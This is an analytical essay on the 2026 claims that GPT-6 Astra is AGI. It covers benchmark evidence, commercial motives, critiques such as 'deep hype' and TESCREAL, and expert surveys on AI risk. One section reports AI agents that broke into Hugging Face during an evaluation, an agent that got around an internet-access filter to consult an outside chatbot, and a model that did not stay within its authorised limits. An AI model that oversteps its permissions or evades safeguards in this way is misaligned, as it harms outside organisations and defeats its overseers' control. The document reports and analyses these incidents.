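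The society then compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades, which the two executives had not done. The results were uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Nobody had directly tested Astra on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed a test of ten very different tasks, with success at eight or more counting as strong evidence of generality. Marcus cited this test in his response to Huang.

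The society also separates what Astra did from what OpenAI's other models did. Within days of the declarations, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model generated the proof, and Astra helped to formalise and verify it. Brockman had spoken of what "these models" could do. A company can't establish AGI by pooling the achievements of several models if the term means one system with many abilities. Pooling them is fair if AGI means something closer to Drexler's collection of services, but then Astra itself would not be the AGI.

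OpenAI could have applied its own definition of AGI, because its GDPval benchmark measures economically valuable work, which is what the Charter's definition is about. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* points out that the launch materials left GDPval out. A company may omit a benchmark for harmless reasons, so the omission is not evidence that Astra did badly. But Brockman announced the AGI era without the result that bore most directly on his company's definition.

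A high GDPval score would not have satisfied everyone. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026) that "economically valuable" contains a value judgement. She said that what counts depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and that the phrase ranks productivity above care or ethical judgement. She found OpenAI's other definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", no easier to measure, because it does not specify which humans, at which tasks, or with which tools. She therefore does not think the public evidence can establish that Astra is AGI.

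Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, said "I'd eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Anyone with access to the model could test this by giving it and a child the same tasks. Finding one such task would show only that Astra fails a strict definition of AGI, such as Hassabis's. Morris and colleagues would allow a few failures.

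### Commercial interest and sincere belief

Both speakers had a commercial interest in the claim. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* notes that "Welcome to the AGI era" came ahead of a planned stock market listing, when cheaper Chinese models were already affecting debate over OpenAI's and Anthropic's valuations. Huang's interest is clear from his post, because if 100,000 of his processors produced AGI, customers have a reason to want the next 400,000.

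These facts show who would benefit if people believed the claim, but not that the speakers disbelieved it. Brockman told Stratechery that Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence first drew him to the idea of a machine that learns, and that he left the payments company Stripe in 2015 to work on AI. He was writing about AGI in 2019, when OpenAI's best models could barely keep a story going. That record is consistent with sincere belief, but someone whose career and wealth had come to depend on the idea would have much the same record. Huang's record is weaker evidence of a settled conviction, because he called the term meaningless between his two declarations.

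A commercial motive does not make the claim false either. Drug companies profit from saying their drugs work, and many of the drugs do. Regulators deal with this conflict of interest by requiring trials for which the company must name an outcome in advance. The problem with the September declarations is that nobody had named an outcome beforehand.

Before April 2026, a formal declaration of AGI by OpenAI would have had legal consequences under its agreement with Microsoft. From October 2025 until then, OpenAI would also have had to persuade a panel of experts, with Microsoft's money and exclusive rights at stake. When Brockman made the same claim in September, he did not have to persuade anyone, and the claim changed nobody's rights. Such statements are therefore weaker evidence than a declaration that OpenAI would have had to defend.

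The same history also counts against the most cynical reading, that OpenAI used "AGI" purely to make money. OpenAI had the power to declare AGI for years and a strong financial reason to do so, but its chief executive spent part of that time playing down the word. He may have thought that Microsoft would win a dispute over the declaration. Still, a company interested only in the money would be expected to have tried declaring AGI when doing so was worth the most.

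### Whether to keep the term

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, was one of the six board members who in 2023 would have had to decide whether OpenAI had attained AGI. In 2026 she argued that people should stop using the term. She describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas without a single point at the centre. In her account, the term was useful when every existing system was narrow, because listeners could understand roughly what speakers meant.

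AI has become very good at some things while staying poor at others, so it may meet one definition of AGI years before it meets the next. Researchers could once suppose that it would improve evenly, perhaps from the level of a schoolchild to that of a graduate, and satisfy all the definitions at about the same time. The best systems now meet some people's definitions and fall far short of others'. Toner imagines three people who think they are discussing the same thing. One means OpenAI's o3 with access to tools, another means AI that could run a civilisation without people, and the third means a conscious machine that works exactly like a brain.

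She recommends that people who expect AI to change everything name the change that would do it:

- AI that fully automates AI research, which could start an intelligence explosion.
- AI as adaptable as people, which could cause massive and permanent job losses.
- AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips, and could therefore do without them.
- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration, which should change how people treat it.

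The four items on Toner's list could arrive years apart, and each would call for a different response. A government worried about jobs would need to know about adaptability and would learn little from a declaration covering all four. The list also makes disagreements easier to settle, because two people who argue about whether Astra is AGI might agree that it still depends on people for electricity.

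Toner suggests "superintelligence" for people who only want to say that AI will go far beyond its present level. She admits that the term is as fuzzy as "AGI" but thinks superintelligence is still far enough away to serve as a direction. One reader replied that weak and misleading definitions of the word were already appearing. If so, it may stop being a useful replacement once a company has a product to sell under that name.

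The case for keeping the term "AGI" is that a shared goal can guide work without an exact definition. Brockman and Sutskever connected OpenAI's mission to the founding conjecture of the field, which concerned every aspect of learning rather than one skill at a time. The same goal still influenced what the company built in 2026, when Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI did not want separate products for consumers and businesses: "We want to build one AGI, one system, one unified stack." It had cancelled its video product, Sora, to focus its effort. Researchers can choose to build a broad system over a collection of specialised products without knowing exactly how broad it must be. Toner agrees that vague concepts such as justice are useful as long as people understand roughly what a speaker means.

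A promise that depends on AGI needs a more precise definition of the term than a goal does. The commitment in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing was admirable, but it applied only if another project came close to AGI, so a rival that tried to invoke it would first have had to agree with OpenAI on what AGI was. Microsoft and OpenAI had lawyers, a private definition and a panel of experts to help them settle that question, but they still preferred to write a date into their agreement.

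## Critical studies that treat AGI as hype or ideology

Some critics think the vagueness of "AGI", which made the term awkward in a contract, helps AI companies raise money and put off regulation. Others object to the idea's origins or its effect on research. These critics mostly study the people who talk about AGI and what they gain from it, so a new benchmark score rarely resolves their objections.

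### A promise that nobody can check

Ordinary hype ends fairly soon. A company promises a product, investors rush in because they fear missing out, and the excitement fades if the product disappoints. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that AGI is a case of "deep hype", which can last much longer because it promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite time. His argument has four steps:

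1. Nobody agrees on what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive or how it will make money.
2. Its promoters fill the gap with "sociotechnical fictions". These are scenarios, forecasts and prototypes that treat a future technology as if it were nearly here, and people believe them because they come from scientists and engineers.
3. Each investor can see a different opportunity in so vague a promise, and no failed product refutes it.
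4. The money therefore keeps coming, and huge projects such as the $500 billion Stargate data-centre plan make the promise look more solid.

He contrasts AGI with insulin. A drug supposed to control blood sugar either does so or doesn't, and its makers can't easily excuse a failure by saying they meant something else.

Venture capital, which funds risky young companies in the hope of a few enormous successes, suits this kind of promise. A 2% chance of getting back a hundred times the stake is worth twice the stake on average. An investor can therefore back an AGI company while expecting it to fail, so the $40 billion that OpenAI set out to raise in April 2025 doesn't show that its backers thought AGI was likely.

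Belsunces Gonçalves uses as evidence public statements by people who promote AGI or warn about it. He draws on OpenAI's Charter and policy papers, Altman's blog posts, interviews with Hassabis, testimony to the US Senate, and manifestos by the investor Marc Andreessen and by Goertzel, who looks forward to people uploading their minds. He sorts them under nine kinds of uncertainty. Four concern AGI itself (its meaning, uses, timing and commercial value), and five concern its effects on government, the economy, international rivalry, human survival and ethics.

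He doesn't explain how he chose the statements, and he acknowledges that ChatGPT helped him find some of his material. The collection can illustrate deep hype but can't show how common it is. He also wrongly places an open letter calling for a pause in AI training six days after Altman's Senate testimony of May 2023, though by his own dates it came almost eight weeks earlier. He credits Goertzel and Pennachin with coining "AGI", which supports his claim that radical libertarians conceived the idea, but Gubrud, who was worried about an arms race, used the term first.

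The forecasts he collects are his best evidence. They differ a good deal in how easily anyone could check them.

| Forecast | When someone could check it |
|---|---|
| Legg, 2011: a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 | End of 2028, although a 50% forecast is compatible with either result |
| Altman, September 2024: superintelligence in "a few thousand days" | No fixed date: 2,000 days end in 2030 and 4,000 in 2035 |
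| Amodei, October 2024: possibly as early as 2026, or much later | Never, since no date would contradict it |
| Altman, January 2025: OpenAI knows how to build AGI, and AI agents will soon join the workforce | The part about agents, once someone defines "soon" |
| Hassabis, June 2025: AGI "will begin to happen in 2030" | 2030, once someone defines "begin" |

Amodei's forecast fits the theory of deep hype very well, but Legg's fits it poorly. Legg chose his date in 2011, when DeepMind was a small start-up, and he still names 2028 as a possible year for "minimal AGI". If promoters always kept postponing their predicted dates, he should have moved his by now.

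A distant goal is also a different problem from a vague one. Belsunces Gonçalves puts nuclear fusion in the same class as AGI because it is always just out of reach. But engineers can specify that a fusion power station must deliver more energy than it consumes, and critics can hold them to that even after fifty years of delay. Most of his objection doesn't apply to a version of AGI specified that clearly, even if it is far off.

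The theory of deep hype is hard to check because it is difficult to think of anything a developer could say that would count against it. In Belsunces Gonçalves's account, promoters create urgency by saying that AGI is near and avoid accountability by saying that it is distant. Promises of abundance and warnings of extinction both attract investors. Altman's statement that the world will go on much as before also fits the theory. Belsunces Gonçalves writes that AGI is a sociotechnical fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible", after describing its feasibility as a matter of controversy. The paper contains no argument that would settle that controversy.

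His claim that changes in forecasts often reflect funding cycles and competition would be easy to test. Someone could compare the dates on which executives revised their forecasts with the dates of funding rounds, and with the revisions of researchers who had nothing to sell. If both groups revised their forecasts after a strong new model appeared, the model is the more likely cause. If only the executives revised theirs, and did so just before they needed money, the evidence would support his claim.

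### How a future solution displaces present questions

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, made a more political case in a 2025 report chapter on the mythology of AGI. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". Its reasoning is roughly this:

1. Promoters present AGI as the solution to almost every hard problem.
2. A solution to everything seems more important than any partial remedy, and seems to justify whatever it costs on the way.
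3. Governments therefore have an excuse to neglect the harm that existing AI does, and to help the companies that promise the solution.
4. Power moves to those companies and to technical experts, and away from people who know the problems at first hand.

AI Now's clearest example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. He dismissed objections to the energy that data centres use by saying that people aren't set up to coordinate on climate change, so AGI has the best chance of solving it. AI Now replies that dealing with climate change takes political will, cooperation between countries, and money to house people who lose their homes, none of which a smarter machine supplies. Enthusiasts for AGI can leave the machine to work out the solution, whereas enthusiasts for earlier technical fixes had to explain how those fixes would work.

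The chapter also describes how outsiders displace people with relevant knowledge. Researchers announced in Nature that an automated, AI-guided laboratory had discovered more than forty new materials, and two materials chemists soon found systematic errors in the work. Nurses have had to argue for a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents have had to do the same over facial recognition in schools. If everyone assumes that a machine will soon know more than such people do, AI Now expects them to have even less influence.

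It also cites the Strategic Computing Initiative as a historical warning. The Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the initiative in the 1980s, and it was supposed to bring broad advances in AI. Its supporters pointed to military uses and to the danger that Japan would get ahead. The initiative failed by its own standards. Today's talk of a race with China does resemble this, but the initiative is one case, and the same agencies have backed technologies that worked.

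AI Now's objection to Schmidt's argument is strong because it holds even if AGI is coming. A reader who expects AGI in 2030 still has to ask whether a particular data centre brings it closer, and whether cutting emissions in the meantime would be cheaper than waiting. A believer can partly answer the point about political will, because technology can reduce how much of it a problem requires. Solar panels became cheap enough for governments to adopt them without asking voters for much sacrifice, and AI might help make other remedies cheap enough too.

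The claim that talk of AGI displaces other questions is harder to establish. AI Now supports it with telling quotations, but the claim is causal. It implies that governments would have done more about present harms without such talk, when they might have done nothing, as is often the case. The EU's AI Act is evidence against displacement, since legislators regulated existing uses of AI and the most powerful general-purpose models in the same law, without mentioning AGI. AI Now doesn't compare countries where officials talk a great deal about AGI with countries where they don't, which would be a start towards testing the claim.

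AI Now's most disputed claim in the chapter is that the people most afraid of AGI have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry, because saying a machine could end the world makes it sound worth owning. AI Now also argues that warnings encourage the idea of an arms race and reduce the debate to whether to go faster or slower. Its example is OpenAI's 2015 founding statement, which said that human-level AI could do enormous good or enormous damage. OpenAI was then a nonprofit with nothing to sell, so the statement could attract donors and staff but not customers.

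This criticism may be right about the effect of warnings, but a warning can increase sales and still give people information they need about a danger.

### The TESCREAL bundle and the claim of descent from eugenics

In a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, argued that people are driven to build AGI by a group of seven beliefs, whose initials spell TESCREAL. The definitions below follow *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay by Brennan, a critic of the idea, in a magazine close to effective altruism.

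| Belief or movement | What its followers hold |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance themselves, for example with far longer lives or new senses |
| Extropianism | People should settle space and become, or create, many kinds of "posthuman" minds |
| Singularitarianism | People will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium term |
| Cosmism | Nearly the same as extropianism |
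| Rationalism | People can learn to make better decisions and form truer beliefs; Yudkowsky founded the community |
| Effective altruism | People should use reason and evidence to do as much good as possible |
| Longtermism | Effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics |

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, explains that Gebru and Torres used the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on who funded whom, and histories of eugenics. Their argument goes as follows:

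1. The first eugenicists, beginning with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century, wanted to improve the "human stock" by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others. A second wave in the 1990s hoped to improve people with genetic engineering, within a single generation.
2. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, and the other six movements are closely connected to it through shared ideas and members.
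3. Discriminatory attitudes survive in these communities, most visibly in their preoccupation with IQ.
4. Rich people who hold some of these views, or share their vision of the future, have put tens of billions of dollars into the movements, and this has motivated much of the work on AGI.
5. The result is systems with no defined purpose, which nobody can test properly and which harm people now.

Transhumanism has a solid historical link to eugenics. Globaia, which has published a digest of the paper, dates the word "transhumanism" to 1957 and the movement to the late 1980s. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word, was president of the British Eugenics Society. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, extends the claim to AGI and describes the values behind much of the effort to build it as rooted in eugenics.

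Gebru and Torres also use this common origin to explain why AI's greatest enthusiasts and its most frightened critics sound alike, with both expecting either paradise or extinction. Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, part of a series that Torres edited, traces both camps to the same bundle. *Whose Safety?* (2026) builds on the idea, arguing that the threat of apocalypse makes these people want to build AGI first, and that the "humanity" they hope to save leaves out Black and marginalised people.

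Brennan accepts part of this. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and Andreessen thinks that delay kills people, but they share assumptions that most of the public doesn't, such as that human minds aren't special and that the future will soon become very strange. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections. The label helps outsiders notice such assumptions when they are left unstated.

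Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the TESCREAL beliefs as holding them all. An effective altruist, for example, may worry about AI but not care about transhumanism. Torres also draws alarming conclusions from thought experiments, such as those about how many present deaths a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would justify. Brennan answers that moral philosophers invent such cases to find the limits of their principles, and that Torres has little evidence of anyone acting on them. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who are sympathetic to transhumanism, called the TESCREAL thesis a conspiracy theory and said that it ignored the progressive wing of each movement.

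Gebru and Torres acknowledge that many people who work on AGI don't hold these views. That answers some of Brennan's criticism but makes the rest of their claim harder to prove, because they must then show that the beliefs drive the work even of people who don't hold them. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, finds that longtermism can make AGI seem necessary for humanity's future or motivate criticism of AGI as a threat to it. Because longtermism can support both positions, it doesn't explain either very well.

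Commercial demand is a rival explanation to ideology. Customers will pay for an assistant that can do many things, which is reason enough to build one. Meta built its Llama models while Yann LeCun, its best-known AI scientist, rejected the idea of general intelligence. The TESCREAL bundle of ideologies may better explain why anyone founded a company like OpenAI in 2015, when there was no such assistant to sell. But it would still be only part of the history, since researchers were already aiming at human-level machine intelligence in the 1950s, decades before extropians or effective altruists existed.

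Brennan thinks the quarrel is about facts. Someone who expects AI to threaten human survival within 30 years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change: "The philosophy doesn't really enter into it." This is true only if the risk is large. A policy that reduced the chance of extinction by one in a million would save an average of 8,000 of the eight billion people now alive. If a trillion future people also count, it would save more than a million on average and might take priority over almost any hospital. A policy that reduced the risk by ten percentage points would save an average of 800 million living people, so nobody would need to be a longtermist to support it. Torres's worry about values therefore applies most to people who act on tiny probabilities, and Brennan says hardly any of those who worry about AI do.

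The last step of the argument, about systems with no defined purpose, doesn't depend on the history. Testing a system without a list of its uses would be just as serious a problem if the builders of AGI had held different beliefs.

### AGI as a goal for research

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that aiming at AGI makes research worse, and name six "traps" that this goal aggravates. They avoid questions of motive almost entirely. The 16 co-authors, some of whom work at Google and Hugging Face, presented the position paper at a leading machine-learning conference.

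| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of Consensus | People use one word and assume that they share a goal | News reports that mention AGI without saying whose definition they mean |
| Supercharging Bad Science | Vague concepts lead to claims that no result could refute | A paper that credits a model with "imagination" for connecting objects with their visual context |
| Presuming Value-Neutrality | Researchers present a choice of values as a technical matter | Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence |
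| Goal Lottery | Luck or incentives select a goal that has little merit | Chasing the top score on a benchmark because it brings money and fame |
| Generality Debt | Researchers put off deciding what a system is for by calling it general | Papers that rely on "generality" without defining it |
| Normalized Exclusion | People with relevant knowledge have no say in the goal | Claims to replace doctors or other experts that nobody checks with the experts |

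The trap about bad science depends on a distinction between exploratory and confirmatory research. In exploratory research, researchers look for interesting patterns without knowing what they will find, while in confirmatory research they first state a hypothesis and what result would count against it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues complain that much work in machine learning is exploration written up as confirmation. A goal as vague as AGI makes this easier, since researchers can afterwards count almost any improvement as a step towards it.

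Three of the co-authors had developed the point about values in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024). They call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, like "courage". Calling behaviour intelligent implies that it is desirable in some way, so any measure of intelligence depends on a judgement about which behaviour is desirable. They also recall an old complaint that psychologists can validate human intelligence tests only against other intelligence tests.

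Generality is just as ambiguous. The 2025 paper lists eight meanings researchers give it, including the variety of tasks a system can perform, the variety of data it accepts, its success on material it didn't see in training, and whether its performance surprises people. A system could improve by one of these standards and get worse by another. The paper describes a laboratory that promises more generality without saying which kind as taking on a debt, because someone will later have to decide which kind was worth having.

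Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many goals in many ways, and let more disciplines and communities help choose them. The history of neural networks supports the advice about variety. For decades most of the field neglected them, while industry invested in expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, and the field would have lost less time if it had divided its effort among more approaches.

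They also answer the view that researchers should keep AGI as a goal and define it better. They grant that Morris and colleagues' grid of levels avoids some of the traps, and that other attempts might too, but they still reject the goal for three reasons. First, people want AGI as a goal mainly because it unifies the field, which conflicts with having many goals. Second, the words "general" and "intelligence" have such strong associations that a careful definition won't stop people from projecting utopias onto them. Third, if the field does need one overarching aim, it should be to support and benefit human beings.

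That last proposal falls into the first trap the critics describe. Everyone can agree to benefit human beings because nobody has said which ones or how, and OpenAI already promises in its mission statement to benefit all of humanity. The critics could reply that there are established ways to find out whether a product helps its users, and that democratic debate can settle some of the remaining questions. But defenders of AGI as a goal can also point to tests that make that goal more precise.

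Another weakness is that all six traps are older than the current enthusiasm for AGI, as the paper's examples show. The paper claims only that AGI makes the traps worse, and it doesn't measure by how much. One way to measure this would be to compare papers that mention AGI with similar papers that don't, counting how many state a hypothesis in advance and how many of their results other teams can reproduce.

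Their doubts about ARC-AGI look better founded now than when they wrote. They predicted that it would become one more contest for the top score and that the press would make this worse. Many reports of Astra's result did compare scores from different harnesses. But ARC Prize published the results that exposed the mistake, and its games measured something specific about learning, so researchers can evidently do careful work while pursuing AGI.

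This critique depends less than the others on whether AGI is possible. A person could expect AGI in 2028 and still think the field would do better science by aiming at something else.

### What origins and interests can prove

Neither AGI's roots in eugenics nor the profits companies make from it show that AGI is a fantasy. Readers of Gebru and Torres sometimes draw that conclusion from the eugenics, and readers of AI Now from the profits. Galton, who founded eugenics, also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers now use to compare benchmarks, and his aims have no bearing on whether two benchmarks are correlated.

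Origins and interests matter more when testimony is the only evidence. If someone expects AGI soon just because Altman says so, learning about his financial stake should weaken that expectation, but it gives no reason to expect the opposite. Interests also affect which facts a company publishes, so readers have reason to check what is missing, such as Astra's result on OpenAI's own test of economic work. The critics have interests too. Institutes compete for grants and attention, and Brennan was defending a community in a magazine with ties to it, but readers still have to judge their arguments on the evidence.

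Origins matter more in judging a goal, which can't be true or false, than in judging a factual claim. If intelligence is a thick concept, it is reasonable to ask whose idea of a desirable mind the builders of AGI have adopted, and history may help to answer that. But critics still have to show that the old values influence the goal today. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) usefully distinguishes a concept, such as justice, from the particular conceptions of it that different groups hold. The TESCREAL critique concerns one conception of AI safety, which has its own view of AGI's place in human history. Someone can reject that conception and still want AI to be safe.

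The idea that companies invented the danger of AGI to sell products conflicts with the order of events. I. J. Good wondered in 1965 whether an ultraintelligent machine would stay under control, and Gubrud wrote about the military danger in 1997. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded and five years before Microsoft invested in it. Money can explain why these worries spread from small circles to Senate hearings, but not why people first had them. The early dates are consistent with the account of Gebru and Torres, who also think that the ideas came before the money. The dates don't show that the worries were justified.

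### The pauses of August and September 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training after security incidents involving their models, so a sceptic could no longer say that AI companies warned of disaster and carried on exactly as before. In July, OpenAI found that a large group of its agents had probably broken into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Axios reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also breached outside organisations during tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

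In September, the Press Trust of India reported that an OpenAI agent in training had got around a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools until it was confident in new safeguards. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

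Actions like these are better evidence of belief than warnings are, because the company has to give something up. Suppose a company that believes its models are dangerous would shelve such a release 60% of the time, and one that only wants publicity would do so 20% of the time. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should, after seeing the release shelved, think the first three times as likely as the second. If both kinds of company would issue a warning equally often, a warning should not change the odds. The percentages are invented, but the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between them, and critics and believers can argue about its size.

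A critic can argue that the ratio is close to one. By August OpenAI had to answer to a real victim, and any company in that position might stop work to reassure customers and regulators, whatever it believed about the future. A model that does things outside its instructions is also hard to sell to a bank, so shelving it could be ordinary quality control. The pause was also short, at two weeks, and OpenAI launched Astra six days after it restarted its largest run.

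These are good reasons not to treat the pauses as evidence about AGI. An agent that escapes its limits shows a failure of control, and a fairly narrow agent could fail in the same way. But these reasons don't support the claim that the warnings are merely advertising. A company that wanted only to look powerful could have announced the danger and still released the model to eager customers. OpenAI gave up the October release, losing sales and giving its rivals time, even though it had a stock market listing ahead. The simplest explanation is that it believed its systems could do serious harm and that it didn't fully control them. AI Now contrasts the all-powerful machines described in the warnings with the flawed ones that exist, but the July attack suggests that a flawed machine can be powerful enough to be dangerous.

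The pause that began in September could provide evidence, because OpenAI tied its end to safeguards rather than a date. If OpenAI publishes the tests its models must pass, lets outsiders check the results, and stays paused while a competitor releases something better, that would be hard to explain as marketing. If it resumes as soon as a rival gets ahead, or just before it sells shares, without showing that anything has changed, the critics' reading will look much stronger. Internal records would be more informative than the pause. If a court or regulator found costly precautions that OpenAI had never announced, they would be better evidence of belief than any public statement, because precautions kept secret can't serve as marketing.

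## Surveys and structured debates on why experts disagree

Executives and their critics are a small part of the AI field, and both benefit from being believed. Several research groups have asked larger numbers of experts about AGI, and a few have tried to find out why the experts disagree.

### Controllable tool or uncontrollable agent

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports the results of a questionnaire sent to 1,090 people with training or experience in machine learning, of whom 111 responded. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity. Most of those contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and participants in a Cambridge fellowship on AI safety, which also funded the survey.

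Field defined AGI as "AI systems that are better at STEM research than the best human scientists", with or without other advanced abilities. This definition requires great skill but little breadth. Field based nine statements on the main objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts, and respondents rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement, shortened | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
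|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People overstate the catastrophic risks | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
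| Some AIs may have a welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Some of these answers tended to go together, and Field groups them into two clusters. In the first, "AI as a controllable tool", people who expected future AIs to be tools without goals were more likely to call the risks overstated and to think that an off switch would always work. In the second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", people who expected drives for self-preservation to emerge were more likely to want researchers to worry about catastrophe. Those in the tool cluster also wanted AGI sooner.

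These clusters of beliefs don't show that the respondents fall into two camps. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. At 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, so most people could be somewhere in the middle. The table suggests that many are. Since 77% think researchers should be concerned and 43% think people overstate the risks, at least 20% must agree with both.

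The labels also combine the question of whether AI will have goals with the question of whether people can control it. An AI could pursue a goal over many steps and still stop when its supervisors tell it to, which is roughly what Brockman says OpenAI wants. Someone who expects controllable agents doesn't fit either cluster. One respondent objected to a similar confusion and wrote that "Intelligence and Autonomy are orthogonal" and that current LLMs understand a broad range of things but have no motives.

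### Whether sceptics have read the arguments

Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain technical terms. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. The abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it. "Scalable oversight" means ways of supervising AI systems that become more capable than people, and 58% were unfamiliar with it.

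People who knew AI safety terms were less likely to see AI as a controllable tool. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% thought AIs will be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others. Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

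The correlations don't establish this, though it may be true. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and people who work on AI safety learn the vocabulary as part of the job. The safety researchers, most of whom came through the one fellowship, made up 9.3% of respondents, or about ten people. Fewer may have rated the statements, since each of their nine averages matches a whole number of sevenths, as it would if seven people had answered. The 15% is also only three or four people, since at most about 25 knew scalable oversight well.

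One of Field's results counts against the explanation. About half the respondents expected drives for self-preservation to emerge, although most didn't know the term for the argument behind that expectation, so people can evidently encounter an idea without learning its name. A sceptic could also attribute concern to unfamiliarity with ordinary machine learning, because the most concerned participants knew slightly less about it.

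The survey also included an experiment to test whether a short reading could change participants' opinions. Field randomly gave each participant one of four texts: an explanation of AI risk by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a dramatic forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary WIRED article for comparison. Opinions barely changed, and no effect was statistically significant. But the readings took less than five minutes, and only 87 people, about 22 per reading, reached the last part of the survey, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

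Experts' views also seem to vary with where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. One explanation, from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University in Barfield (2025), *Startups and academics clash*, is that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join a company that is betting on them. Company researchers may also see stronger models before anyone else does, or come to believe what their employer needs to be true. Surveying the same people before and after they change jobs would help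 distinguish these explanations.

### Taking the arguments apart

A questionnaire records what people believe but says little about how they got there. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reconstructed experts' reasoning from 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews with scientists, executives and others. They used three LLMs, two working independently and a third comparing their results and deciding. The procedure was as follows:

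1. The models summarised what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI.
2. They broke each summary into conclusions and premises, and supplied premises that the argument needed but the speaker had left out. They labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value.
3. They paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, and checked whether one person could hold both.
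4. If not, they looked for the premises that conflicted. They called a conflict a "root" if it would remain after the speakers had settled the others.

On existential risk, this produced 9,182 pairs, 82% of which had contradictory conclusions. Koçak and colleagues then compared the roots with the premises. If 29% of the premises in a debate are about causes, one would expect about 29% of the conflicts to be about causes too.

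| Kind of premise | Existential risk: expected share | Existential risk: actual share of roots | Jobs: expected share | Jobs: actual share of roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

The two sides of the debate on existential risk mostly disagree about what will happen and what causes what. Values divided people more in the debate on AI companions, where speakers disagreed about whether a relationship with a machine can be as good as one with a person, but that debate was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

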